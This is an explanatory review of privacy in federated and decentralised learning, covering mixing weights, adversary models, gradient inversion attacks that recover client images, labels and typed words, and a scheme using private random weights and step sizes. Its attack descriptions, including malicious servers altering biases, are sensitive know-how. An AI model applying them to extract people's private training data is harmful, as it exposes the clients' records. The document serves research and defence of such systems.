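# Whether random mixing weights protect client data in federated learning, and what they guarantee

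## What clients send, who can see it, and what mixing means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and share only the result, and some procedure merges the results into a common model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. A client is a participant that holds private data and trains on it locally (called an agent or node in the literature on networks without a server). An update is what the client sends after local training.

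Keeping the raw data on the client does not guarantee privacy, because the client computes its update from those data. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the records behind it and usually contains much less. But Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019) conceded in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the basic method offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". Encryption can provide the missing protection but takes more computing time, and added noise can provide it but reduces accuracy. Obfuscation is meant to avoid both drawbacks by having the client hide its update with random factors or transformations that only it knows. In many of these schemes, the random factors are the weights that clients use to average each other's values. Researchers disagree about how much this hides.

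### One round with a server

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $x$ below. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a record. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each parameter, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

At the start of a round of federated averaging, the server sends the current model $x^t$ to a random selection of clients. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training records, computes the gradient $g_k$ of its average loss and sends it back. If every client takes part, the server then updates the model with step size $\eta$:

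$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The client could instead take the step itself and return the changed model $x_k^{t+1} = x^t - \eta g_k$. The server would average the changed models with the same weights $n_k/n$ and get the same result. McMahan and colleagues preferred this form because it lets a client take many local steps before sending anything, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

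The two forms give an observer similar information. After a single local step, anyone who has both $x^t$ and $x_k^{t+1}$ can subtract the second from the first, divide by $\eta$ and obtain $g_k$ exactly. After several local steps of the same size, the same calculation gives the sum of the gradients from those steps. The sum is less detailed than the individual gradients, but it still comes from client $k$'s data alone.

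### One round without a server

In decentralised training each client keeps its own copy $x_i$ of the model and exchanges messages only with a few neighbours. The standard method is decentralised gradient descent, which Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, write as

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j^t - \eta\, g_i^t$$

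Here $w_{ij}$ is the mixing weight that client $i$ gives to the copy held by client $j$, and it is zero if the two have no link. The sum pulls the copies together, while the gradient term lowers the client's own loss. Without the gradient term, the rule is gossip averaging, in which neighbours repeatedly average their copies and, under certain conditions on the weights, all converge to the mean of the starting values. In a common variant, the client takes its gradient step first and then sends out the result for averaging. In both versions, clients send each other models rather than gradients.

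Speed is a reason to drop the server, as well as privacy. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that decentralised training was up to ten times faster than a well-tuned central system on slow networks.

### What the mixing weights preserve

The mixing matrix $W$ is a table of all the weights. Row $i$ holds the weights that client $i$ applies to the values it combines, and column $j$ holds the weights that clients across the network apply to client $j$'s value. Normally, no weight is negative.

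A matrix is row-stochastic if every row sums to one. Each client then computes a proper average, and if all clients already hold the same value, mixing leaves it unchanged. A matrix is column-stochastic if every column sums to one. Each client's value is then distributed in full, so the total over all clients stays the same. A doubly stochastic matrix has both properties.

Training needs both the row-sum and column-sum conditions. Xi, Wu and Khan (2015), in *On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks*, derived what happens when one is missing. With the row-sum condition alone, the clients agree on a model, but it minimises an objective that weights some clients more than others. With the column-sum condition alone, the average of the clients' copies approaches the right model, but the copies don't agree.

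A small example, not taken from the literature, shows the difference. Three clients are connected in a line, so client 2 has two neighbours and clients 1 and 3 have one each. They hold the values 3, 12 and 6, whose mean is 7. Chen and colleagues describe the Metropolis rule, a common way to get a doubly stochastic matrix. The weight on a link is 1/(1 + the larger of the two clients' neighbour counts), and each client gives the remaining weight to its own value. Both links here get a weight of 1/3. Client 1 moves to 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 12 = 6, client 2 to 7, and client 3 to 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 6 = 8. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

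| Rule | Type of matrix | After one round | Total (21 at the start) | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis weights | Doubly stochastic | 6, 7, 8 | 21 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Each receiver takes the plain mean of its own value and its neighbours' | Row-stochastic | 7.5, 7, 9 | 23.5 | 7.71, 7.71, 7.71 |
| Each sender splits its value equally among itself and its neighbours | Column-stochastic | 5.5, 8.5, 7 | 21 | 6, 9, 6 |

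Under the plain-mean rule, the clients agree on the wrong number because the well-connected client 2 counts for 3/7 of the result instead of 1/3. Under the equal-split rule, the mean stays at 7, but client 2 ends up holding too much. Ratio consensus, also called push-sum, fixes this. Each client sends a second number, which starts at 1, through the same splits and divides its first number by its second at the end. In the example, the second numbers settle at 6/7, 9/7 and 6/7, and all three divisions give 7.

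Server averaging fits the same description. Chen and colleagues write full participation as a matrix whose entries all equal one over the number of clients. (Correct sums do not guarantee convergence, incidentally: two clients that swap values in every round have a doubly stochastic matrix and never settle.)

Secrecy depends heavily on who sets the weights. A receiver can make its own row sum to one, but the sender then has to send its unweighted value, which is 12 for client 2. A sender can make its own column sum to one and apply the weights before sending. Client 2 can therefore send 4 to each neighbour, and nobody else needs to know that the weight was 1/3. According to Wang and Poor (2022), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Inherent Privacy Protection*, conventional algorithms make the weights public because a doubly stochastic matrix requires coordination.

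Sending models instead of gradients does not hide the gradient from an observer who knows the mixing weights and the step size. Suppose client 1 takes a weighted average of 3 and 12 to get 6, then takes a step of size 0.1 against a gradient of 5, so its next message is 5.5. An observer who has seen 3, 12 and 5.5 can use the weights to compute the 6, then recover the gradient as (6 − 5.5) / 0.1 = 5.

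### Who is watching

Most work on these schemes assumes an honest-but-curious adversary, meaning a participant or server that follows the protocol but tries to learn others' data from what it receives. A malicious server could do more, such as sending clients altered models that make their updates reveal more.

The honest-but-curious server can observe the most in ordinary federated averaging. It receives every participating client's update in every round. It knows which model each client started from, and it knows the averaging weights because it applies them. An ordinary client sees only the models the server sends it.

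Without a server, a single neighbour sees its own state and the messages sent to it, and it knows at least its own row of the mixing matrix. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, think it unsafe to assume that the rest stays hidden. The network is often public knowledge, as with collaborations between hospitals, and the rule that each row and column sums to one can reveal missing entries. In the three-client line, client 2 knows that its own row is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and that clients 1 and 3 have no link. The first column must sum to one, so client 1 gives its own value a weight of 2/3. The first row must also sum to one, so client 1 gives client 2's value a weight of 1/3. The same reasoning gives client 3's weights, so client 2 can work out the entire matrix.

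Colluding clients pool their messages and their rows. No averaging scheme can protect a client if the aggregator colludes with all the others, since, as *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) points out, it can subtract their values from the sum. If clients 1 and 3 above learn the total of 21, they can subtract their own 3 and 6 to get client 2's 12. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) considers colluders with much less information, who see only the combined value of a neighbourhood and not the exact weights. It distinguishes those who know which clients contributed from those who know only how many.

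An eavesdropper is an outsider who reads messages on the network. Wang and Poor let it read every link, so it sees more of the network than any single client does. It cannot see inside a client, however, so it misses the share that a client keeps for itself. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) uses a more limited adversary, which always knows who sent a message to whom but can read only some of the contents. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) notes that an eavesdropper on a single link between a client and a server obtains both the outgoing model and the returned one, which are enough for the subtraction described earlier. In conventional schemes the eavesdropper also knows the weights, because they are public. Ordinary encryption of the links keeps an eavesdropper from reading the messages,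 but the recipient can still read them.

### Three things to protect

Claims about "privacy" in federated learning can refer to protecting a client's gradient, the training data used to compute it, or membership, which is whether a particular record was in the training set. Revealing membership can be damaging on its own, for example if the training set consists of patients at an HIV clinic.

Sometimes the gradient reveals the data almost directly. Wang and Poor give the example of sensors that jointly work out positions. The gradient is a linear function of a sensor's location, so disclosing one discloses the other. Recovering data from a neural network's gradient takes more work and is called gradient inversion.

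A scheme can also hide one secret but expose another, so it can meet its stated goal and still fail its users. McMahan and colleagues mention in a footnote a text model whose input is a list of the words that occur. Its gradient is non-zero exactly at the entries for words the user typed. If the client multiplies the whole gradient by a secret non-zero number before sending it, an observer no longer knows the gradient's values but can still tell which words the user typed.

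Membership is harder to hide by protecting messages alone, because the finished model may reveal it. Kairouz and colleagues therefore treat how a result is computed and what the result contains as separate privacy problems, and hiding updates addresses the first. Wang and Poor say that in their own scheme, the final model is disclosed once the clients' copies converge.

### The question and four answers to it

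Suppose each sender draws its weights at random and keeps them secret. The method of drawing them is public, as in any published protocol. How much can an observer infer about a client's gradient, the client's records, or whether a particular record is among them, using everything it receives throughout training and whatever it knows from elsewhere?

The weights must follow some rule that keeps the average correct, and an observer can use that rule too. Hiding a weight also doesn't hide everything about the value it multiplies. A neighbour that receives a 4 cannot tell whether it is a third of 12 or half of 8, but if weights always lie between 0 and 1, it learns that the value was at least 4.

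Wang and Poor argue that private random weights and step sizes protect every client, even from an adversary that reads all messages, without reducing accuracy. Others trust random values only when clients add them as masks that sum to zero over the whole group. Much secure aggregation (cryptographic protocols that show the server only the sum of the updates) is based on this idea, and the protection depends on conditions such as a limit on collusion. In *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025) instead use noise of a calibrated size because it gives differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's or client's data can change the probability of any output. They class some earlier uses of correlated noise as obfuscation "without formal guarantees". El Mrini and colleagues show that mixing can be undone. They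 treat each message as a linear equation in the clients' private values, solve the system, and recover data from clients well beyond the attacker's own neighbours. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which private random weights are meant to prevent.

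## How client data are recovered from a shared gradient

Designers of random-weight schemes and their critics disagree about how to hide a client's update, but they agree that it needs hiding because of gradient inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data from a gradient. In the simplest case, anyone who sees the gradient can recover the record behind it with a single division. In harder cases, the attacker has to search for data that would have produced the gradient, and researchers dispute how often that search succeeds in realistic training.

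### The exact case

In a fully connected layer of a neural network, every unit receives the whole input, written $u$ here. Unit $j$ multiplies the input by its own weights $w_j$ and adds a constant $b_j$, its bias, to get $z_j = w_j \cdot u + b_j$. Let $e_j$ be the unit's error, the rate at which the loss $\ell$ changes with $z_j$. For a single training record, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = e_j\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = e_j$$

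The weight gradient is the input times the error, and the bias gradient is the error itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input.

If a client's record is (5, 2, 8) and a unit's error is 0.3, the client sends a weight gradient of (1.5, 0.6, 2.4) and a bias gradient of 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers (5, 2, 8). For a second unit with an error of −0.1, the client sends (−0.5, −0.2, −0.8) and −0.1, which give the same record.

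Suppose the client multiplies the whole gradient by a secret factor of 7 before sending it. The first unit's numbers become (10.5, 4.2, 16.8) and 2.1, and the ratio is still (5, 2, 8). An unknown step size cancels in the same way if the client sends its updated model after one local step. The cancellation depends on all entries sharing one factor, so the simple ratio would no longer work if the client drew a separate factor for each entry.

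*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can use this division to compute the input to any fully connected layer, whatever layers come before or after it, provided at least one of the layer's units has a non-zero error. Image classifiers rarely start with a fully connected layer, though many end with one. At that final layer, the division returns the features that earlier layers extracted from the picture, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the pixels from them.

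The last layer also exposes the label. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the error of output unit $j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, minus one if that class is correct, so only the correct class can have a negative error. *iDLG* (2020) uses that sign to extract the label before looking for the input.

In a keyboard's next-word model, the labels are the words the user typed. Suliman, Leith and Halimi studied Gboard, Google's keyboard, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*. Its model has one output unit for each of 9,502 dictionary words, and the units with negative bias gradients correspond to the typed words. In their simulation, which used Stack Exchange sentences in place of real typing, secure aggregation seemed to add no protection as long as the last layer had a bias. Without the bias, the attack became less effective as more clients'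 gradients were summed.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

For networks with other kinds of layers, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned recovery into a search. The attacker has the client's gradient $g$ and the model that produced it, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input $u'$ and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute the gradient $g(u')$ that they would have produced.
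3. Measure the mismatch $\lVert g(u') - g \rVert^2$, the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients.
4. Adjust the dummy input and label slightly to reduce the mismatch, and go back to step 2.

The attack reverses ordinary training by keeping the model fixed and changing the data. Zhu and colleagues used it to recover digits, small photographs and faces almost exactly. With the language model BERT, they recovered a sentence from a conference website nearly word for word after 30 iterations. They also noted that when there is no server, any participant can use the attack on the neighbours whose gradients it receives.

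Zhu and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favored it. The search needs second derivatives, so they replaced the network's usual activation function with a smoother one and removed its strides (the jumps by which some layers shrink an image). All their networks had random, untrained weights. The search worked less well on batches because reordering the examples leaves the gradient unchanged, so a batch of $N$ examples has $N!$ equivalent solutions and the search has trouble settling on one. Updating one dummy example at a time fixed this for batches of up to eight.

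Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of mismatch a year later. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the data. Their attack therefore minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g(u'),\, g\rangle}{\lVert g(u')\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(u')$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The last term, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and so favours guesses that look like natural images.

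Euclidean distance and cosine mismatch can rank guesses in opposite orders. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4), one guess produces (0.6, 0.8) and another produces (4, 3). The second guess has the smaller Euclidean distance, about 1.4 compared with 4. But the first has the smaller cosine mismatch, 0 compared with 0.04, because its gradient points in exactly the right direction, although it is five times too short. Cosine mismatch ignores length, so a client cannot protect itself against the cosine attack by multiplying its whole gradient by one secret positive number.

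Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 small images using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure where higher is better. A PSNR of 20 means a typical pixel error of a tenth of the brightness range, and 10 means about a third. On the small untrained network from the earlier work, the Euclidean attack scored 46 and the cosine attack 18. On a trained ResNet, a standard image network, the Euclidean attack failed, scoring 6.9, while the cosine attack scored 14.0 and produced recognisable pictures. The two attacks also used different optimisers, and only one had the smoothness term, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the cosine.

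Researchers still use this kind of matching. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. The attack searches over the inputs to an image generator, rather than individual pixels. Because the generator was trained on public pictures, this steers the guesses towards plausible images.

### Separating examples that share one gradient

A client normally averages the gradients of a whole batch. In a fully connected layer, each unit's weight gradient is then a weighted sum of the batch's inputs, so dividing it by the unit's bias gradient gives a blend of those inputs instead of a single one. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that with the right scaling the blend's coefficients sum to one, and they use this constraint to narrow the search for the original inputs. The coefficients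 can be negative, so the blend may not resemble any real record.

The ratio can sometimes nearly isolate one example in a batch when the examples have different labels. Eloul, Silavong and colleagues showed this in *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy* for an untrained classifier, which gives every class roughly the same small probability. In an illustrative case with 100 classes and two examples, A and B, with different labels, the error at the output unit for A's class is about −0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. The ratio at that unit is 1.01 times A minus 0.01 times B, which is almost A. If A and B share a label, both errors are about −0.99 and the ratio is the average of A and B. Eloul and colleagues therefore propose, as a defence, using batches in which every example has the same label.

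Inactive units can also help an attacker recover examples. The common ReLU activation outputs zero whenever $z_j$ is negative, and an example that leaves a unit at zero contributes nothing to that unit's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, the ratio for that unit equals that example exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extended this to examples that are never the only one to activate a unit. Suppose A alone activates one unit, and A and B together activate another. The attacker recovers A, then subtracts A's contribution from the second unit's gradient. The remaining gradient comes only from B, so its ratio equals B. Subtracting B's contribution from other units' gradients may then allow the attacker to recover more examples.

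The attacker first has to tell real examples from blends, because one wrong subtraction would spoil every later step. To do this, the attacker runs each candidate through the model and checks whether some label reproduces the observed bias gradient. A real example passes with its true label, so the attacker also learns the label.

The table shows the average share of a batch that the attack recovered from one gradient as the server ordinarily sees it. HARUS contains motion-sensor records, and the other datasets contain images.

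| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The recovered examples are exact copies, which is much better than searches usually achieve. But the network had only two layers, with random weights and a fully connected first layer of 1,000 units, and the client took a single gradient step. The cascade also recovers unusual examples first, because they activate units that few others do, so a low average recovery rate does not mean that people with unusual records are safe.

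*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses independent component analysis, a method that can separate individual voices from several recordings of a crowded room. Each microphone records a different sum of the same voices, just as each unit's weight gradient is a different sum of the same inputs. The method doesn't need to know the weights in those sums. A sum of independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so the algorithm recombines the gradients to make the results look as little like a bell curve as possible. Each result should then be close to one original input. The method needs at least as many distinct sums as there are examples, and it can't determine the inputs' order or scale. Its accuracy is limited because real records aren't fully independent. Attackers can also use such methods on values that clients have mixed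 with each other.

### How well the attacks work in realistic training

Two large evaluations found gradient matching much weaker than its reputation suggests. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call it "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Their clearest evidence is that treating the summed gradients of several local steps as one gradient introduces an error that grows with each step. They measured the reconstructed images with LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the original, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of one attack's reconstructions rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight.

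They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some different batch produces the same gradient. For a network of 11.7 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, the limit is 77 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels (calculated from the theorem, not a published figure). Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be much lower, and in their tests the attacks did well only below about 30 images per batch and 64 × 64 pixels. Even fairly good reconstructions lost private details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was still visible.

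Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker one image, one local step and the correct label. Of five modern networks trained on full-size ImageNet pictures, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. Small design choices also affected leakage, as a ResNet-18 that normalises its signals before each convolution leaked recognisable content, while an otherwise similar one that normalises them afterwards did not.

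Valadi and colleagues caution that they tested only one target image per setting and gave the attacker no image generator or other learned prior. They cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that reconstructed full-size images from transformer gradients using statistics from a second trained network. They also warn that common medical-imaging networks resemble the designs they found vulnerable. The two healthcare providers in a trial of heart-failure prediction did not extend the project after Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that model weights might expose patient data.

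In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about realistic training. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and damps steps that would overshoot. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images and a pretrained network, it reached a PSNR of 23.1, while three earlier attacks scored between 9.9 and 11.3. With batches of 64, it reached 19.0 on ImageNet, 22.2 on photographs of skin lesions and 16.1 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. They ran the attack at intervals up to round 10,000, whereas Du and colleagues had found that inversion works only early in training.

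In the hardest undefended setting, clients took 12 local steps on batches of 16 tissue images. Fan and colleagues rate the risk there as medium to high, which on their scale means an attacker could recover the content of between a small portion and most of the images. The clients used a small step size of 0.0001, so the model probably changed little between steps and the summed gradients stayed close to a single large-batch gradient. Larger steps should make the attack harder.

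Researchers disagree about why searches fail. Fan and colleagues say that a gradient usually has far more entries than the image has pixels, so the right answer is probably unique and earlier attacks didn't find it. In one test, an older attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, although the true image stayed below 0.1 even with visible noise added, so the attack had not reached any match, true or false.

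Valadi and colleagues think the gradient often doesn't expose the image in a usable form. They moved step by step from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For three object detectors in normal training, at least one random step reduced the gradient mismatch more than the correct step did in 88–97% of comparisons. That explains why this search fails, but a different measure of mismatch could guide the attacker better. FedLeak's gains on ordinary classifiers suggest this can happen, so the negative results are better evidence about the attacks tested than about what a gradient contains.

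These limits all assume an honest server. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi raised recovery to 98% for a batch of 300 ImageNet images by having a malicious server change only the first layer's biases. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attacks large batches without changing the network's architecture. Du and colleagues consider such tampering easy for clients to detect, but that helps only if clients inspect the models they receive.

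An attacker may not need a client's gradient to recover its data from a language model. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues let a malicious client keep copies of the shared model from intermediate rounds and prompt them with the beginning of a sensitive sentence. The client got the model to complete up to 71% of the other clients' secrets exactly when it also altered the weights most responsible for memorising such text, and up to 63% without tampering during training. The attacker uses only the models that the server sends to every participant, so hiding the individual updates would not prevent this attack.

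## The case for private random mixing weights and step sizes

Designers of random-weight schemes consider the drawbacks of both encryption and added noise too great. Wang and Poor cite a 1,000- to 10,000-fold slowdown for general secure computation. They argue that homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, protects clients only against a central server, and that noise strong enough to stop gradient inversion spoils the model.

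The alternative relies on training's tolerance for imprecise steps. Stochastic gradient descent finds a good model even though each gradient comes from a small sample of the data. A client can therefore add some imprecision of its own by choosing random step sizes and keeping them secret, and the errors average out over many rounds.

### What a client sends

In Wang and Poor's algorithm, client $j$ sends its neighbour $i$ one list of numbers in round $t$:

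$$v_{ij}^t = w_{ij}\,x_j^t - b_{ij}^t\,\Lambda_j^t\,g_j^t$$

Client $i$ adds up everything it receives, plus the share it kept for itself, and the total is its new model $x_i^{t+1}$.

The first term is client $j$'s model $x_j$ times an ordinary mixing weight. These weights form a fixed, doubly stochastic matrix, so an adversary may well know them. The second term carries the gradient $g_j$ and the randomness. $\Lambda_j$ is a diagonal matrix of step sizes, one for each entry of the gradient, which client $j$ draws independently in every round from a distribution with a fixed mean for that round. Multiplying by $\Lambda_j$ therefore scales each entry of the gradient by a slightly wrong amount. The weights $b_{ij}$ then divide the resulting step among client $j$ and its neighbours. Client $j$ also draws these weights at random, but they must be nonnegative and sum to one.

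In a made-up example, the three clients in a line hold 3, 12 and 6, and each link has a weight of 1/3. Client 2 has a gradient of 5 and draws a step size of 0.2, so its step is 1. It draws shares of this step: 0.5 for client 1, 0.2 for client 3 and 0.3 for itself. It subtracts each share from its weighted model, 12/3 = 4, so it sends 3.5 to client 1 and 3.8 to client 3, and keeps 3.7. In the conventional algorithm, client 1 would have received the model, 12. Here it receives 3.5 and cannot tell how much of that comes from the model and how much from the gradient.

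An eavesdropper on both links can add the two messages to get 7.3, which is two thirds of client 2's model minus seven tenths of its step. The eavesdropper may know the two thirds but not the seven tenths, because client 2 never transmits the share it keeps. Wang and Poor base their claim to withstand an adversary that reads every message on this missing share. Earlier schemes that preserved accuracy generally needed at least one neighbour or link that the adversary couldn't access.

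Private random mixing weights and step sizes don't increase the number or size of messages compared with ordinary decentralised training. Some faster algorithms double the traffic by having clients exchange a running estimate of the overall gradient along with the model each round, which adds a lot of data when the model has hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Why training still converges

Adding up the new models of all $m$ clients and dividing by $m$ gives the movement of the average model:

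$$\bar{x}^{t+1} = \bar{x}^t - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Lambda_j^t\, g_j^t$$

The random shares $b_{ij}$ do not appear in the average because each client's shares sum to one, so its whole step is included however it was divided. In the example, client 2's three pieces are 3.5, 3.8 and 3.7, which add up to 11, its model of 12 minus its step of 1. The ordinary mixing weights also preserve the total.

The random step sizes remain in the formula, but each has the same mean, $\bar\lambda_j^t$, for every entry of the gradient. On average the client therefore steps in the right direction, and the deviations act like the sampling noise that training already tolerates. Wang and Poor need three conditions on the step sizes:

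- The means must add up to infinity over all rounds, so that the clients can reach the optimum however far away they start.
- The squares of the means and the variances must each have a finite sum, so that the random deviations die out.
- The differences between clients' means must also have a finite sum, because a client that always took larger steps would pull the model towards its own data.

A mean of $1/t$ for every client satisfies all three. Clients can publish this mean without revealing the values they draw, and a client can secretly depart from it in a limited number of rounds.

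Under these conditions, Wang and Poor prove that all clients converge to the same optimal model if the overall loss is convex (bowl-shaped), even if some clients' own losses are not. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they assume that gradients are bounded and prove that the clients' models converge to one another and that a weighted average of the squared overall gradient goes to zero. With a further smoothness assumption, the expected squared gradient also goes to zero. The clients then approach a point where the loss is flat, which is the usual guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on such problems. Clients that add noise of a constant size to their models would not converge exactly in this way.

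### The privacy theorem

Wang and Poor concede that the shares $b_{ij}$ alone would give weak protection. Each share is a single number that multiplies the whole step, so it doesn't hide the ratios between the gradient's entries, and those ratios can be enough to recover a record exactly. They therefore leave the shares out of their privacy analysis and rely on $\Lambda_j$, which multiplies each entry by its own random number. They keep the shares as a second safeguard in case an adversary learns both $\Lambda_j$ and $x_j$. The adversary could then work out the ratios but not the gradient's size.

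Their measure of privacy is conditional differential entropy, $h(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty left about a continuous quantity $X$ after the adversary has observed $Y$. A quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length $L$ has an entropy of $\ln L$, so a wider range of possibilities means a higher entropy. The measure is useful because it sets a minimum for the average squared error of any estimate $\hat{X}$ that the adversary could compute from $Y$:

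$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\hat{X}(Y))^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{e^{2h(X\mid Y)}}{2\pi e}$$

Theorem 5 applies this to one entry $g$ of the gradient and its step size $\lambda$. Wang and Poor let the adversary see the product $\lambda g$ directly, not masked by the model or the random share. They assume that $g$ is uniform on $[-\kappa, \kappa]$, that the adversary knows $\kappa$, and that $\lambda$ is independent of $g$ and uniform on $[0, 2\bar\lambda]$, with $2\bar\lambda \le \kappa$. For $\kappa = 5$ they compute a remaining entropy of at least 1.0322, which implies a squared error of at least 0.4614. An adversary that sees no message and guesses zero has a squared error of 8.33, which is the variance of $g$ and is not given in the paper.

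Wang and Poor present this figure as the protection left when the average step size has shrunk to zero. They contrast it with additive noise, which stops protecting anything as it fades. Their formula contains an integral that they evaluate numerically. Solving it exactly (a calculation not in their paper) gives a simpler result:

$$h(g \mid \lambda g) = \ln\kappa - \gamma, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

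Here $\gamma$ is Euler's constant. The average step size $\bar\lambda$ no longer appears, because an adversary who knows it can divide the observed product by it. This supports the paper's claim that protection doesn't weaken as the steps shrink, but contradicts its remark that a larger average step size gives better protection.

The proof covers a single product from a single round. It gives no bound for an adversary that combines messages from many rounds, during which a client's gradient may change only slowly.

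### The experiments

In a small convex problem, five sensors jointly estimated an unknown quantity from 100 noisy measurements each. Over 1,000 runs, the randomised algorithm was faster and more accurate on average than the conventional decentralised algorithm of Lian and colleagues.

The main experiment used the same five-client network to train an image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model was a convolutional network with four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units and about 1.68 million parameters. It used smooth sigmoid activations because the convergence theorem does not cover ReLU. In iteration $t$, each client drew a separate number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for every parameter and used the step size

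$$\frac{1-\rho/t}{t}$$

It also drew new shares $b_{ij}$. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the randomised algorithm learned faster than the conventional one with step size $1/t$ and ended slightly more accurate.

Wang and Poor then ran the gradient-matching attack of Zhu and colleagues, with an attacker that could read every message. The attacker recovered the training image when the conventional algorithm was used, and the attack's error fell to zero. With the randomised algorithm, the error stayed large and no recognisable image appeared.

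To compare their scheme with adding noise, they replaced the random weights with equal shares for every recipient, used a fixed step size of $1/t$, and added Gaussian noise to the gradients. The table shows the results, each averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Noise level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0000003 |
| 0.0001 | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.10 |
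| 0.001 | 78.1% | 78.7% | 16.4 |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 58.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 340 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 1,221 |

By their estimate, people can no longer recognise the images once the attack error reaches 50. The lowest noise level that achieved this was 0.01, at which the classifier did no better than guessing among ten digits. In this test, noise protected the images only at levels that made the model useless, while the randomised algorithm kept its accuracy.

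The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The noise levels are a factor of ten apart, so a level between 0.001 and 0.01 might have preserved some accuracy. Wang and Poor also don't translate the noise into a differential-privacy guarantee, so the table doesn't show how strong a guarantee each level gives. And they tried only one attack, which was designed for unmodified gradients, so an attacker who knew the scheme might have succeeded.

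The step sizes in the experiment were also much less random than those in the theorem. They could be anywhere between 0 and 1 in the first iteration, but only between 0.09 and 0.1 in the tenth. By the hundredth, the step sizes for different entries differed by at most 1%. From then on, $\Lambda_j$ hid almost nothing about the ratios between entries, and most of the obfuscation came from the shares and the unknown model. Step sizes drawn uniformly from the wider range between 0 and $2/t$ would also satisfy the convergence conditions, but Wang and Poor report no accuracy for that choice.

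### Randomising only the first rounds

Other schemes use much more variable random weights, but only at the start. The simplest are for plain averaging, where each client has one private number and all the clients want to know the mean.

Push-sum reveals those numbers immediately, because each client applies the same weights to its private number and to a second number, which starts at 1, and sends both results. If client 2 holds 12 and uses a weight of 1/3 for each neighbour, it sends each one 4 and 1/3, and the neighbour divides 4 by 1/3 to get 12.

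*Dynamics-Based Algorithm-Level Privacy Preservation for Push-Sum Average Consensus* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) closes this leak by using different weights for the two numbers in the first few rounds. The weights for the private number can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and don't have to sum to one. To keep the total correct, each client subtracts what it sends and adds what it receives. After these rounds, the clients switch to ordinary push-sum.

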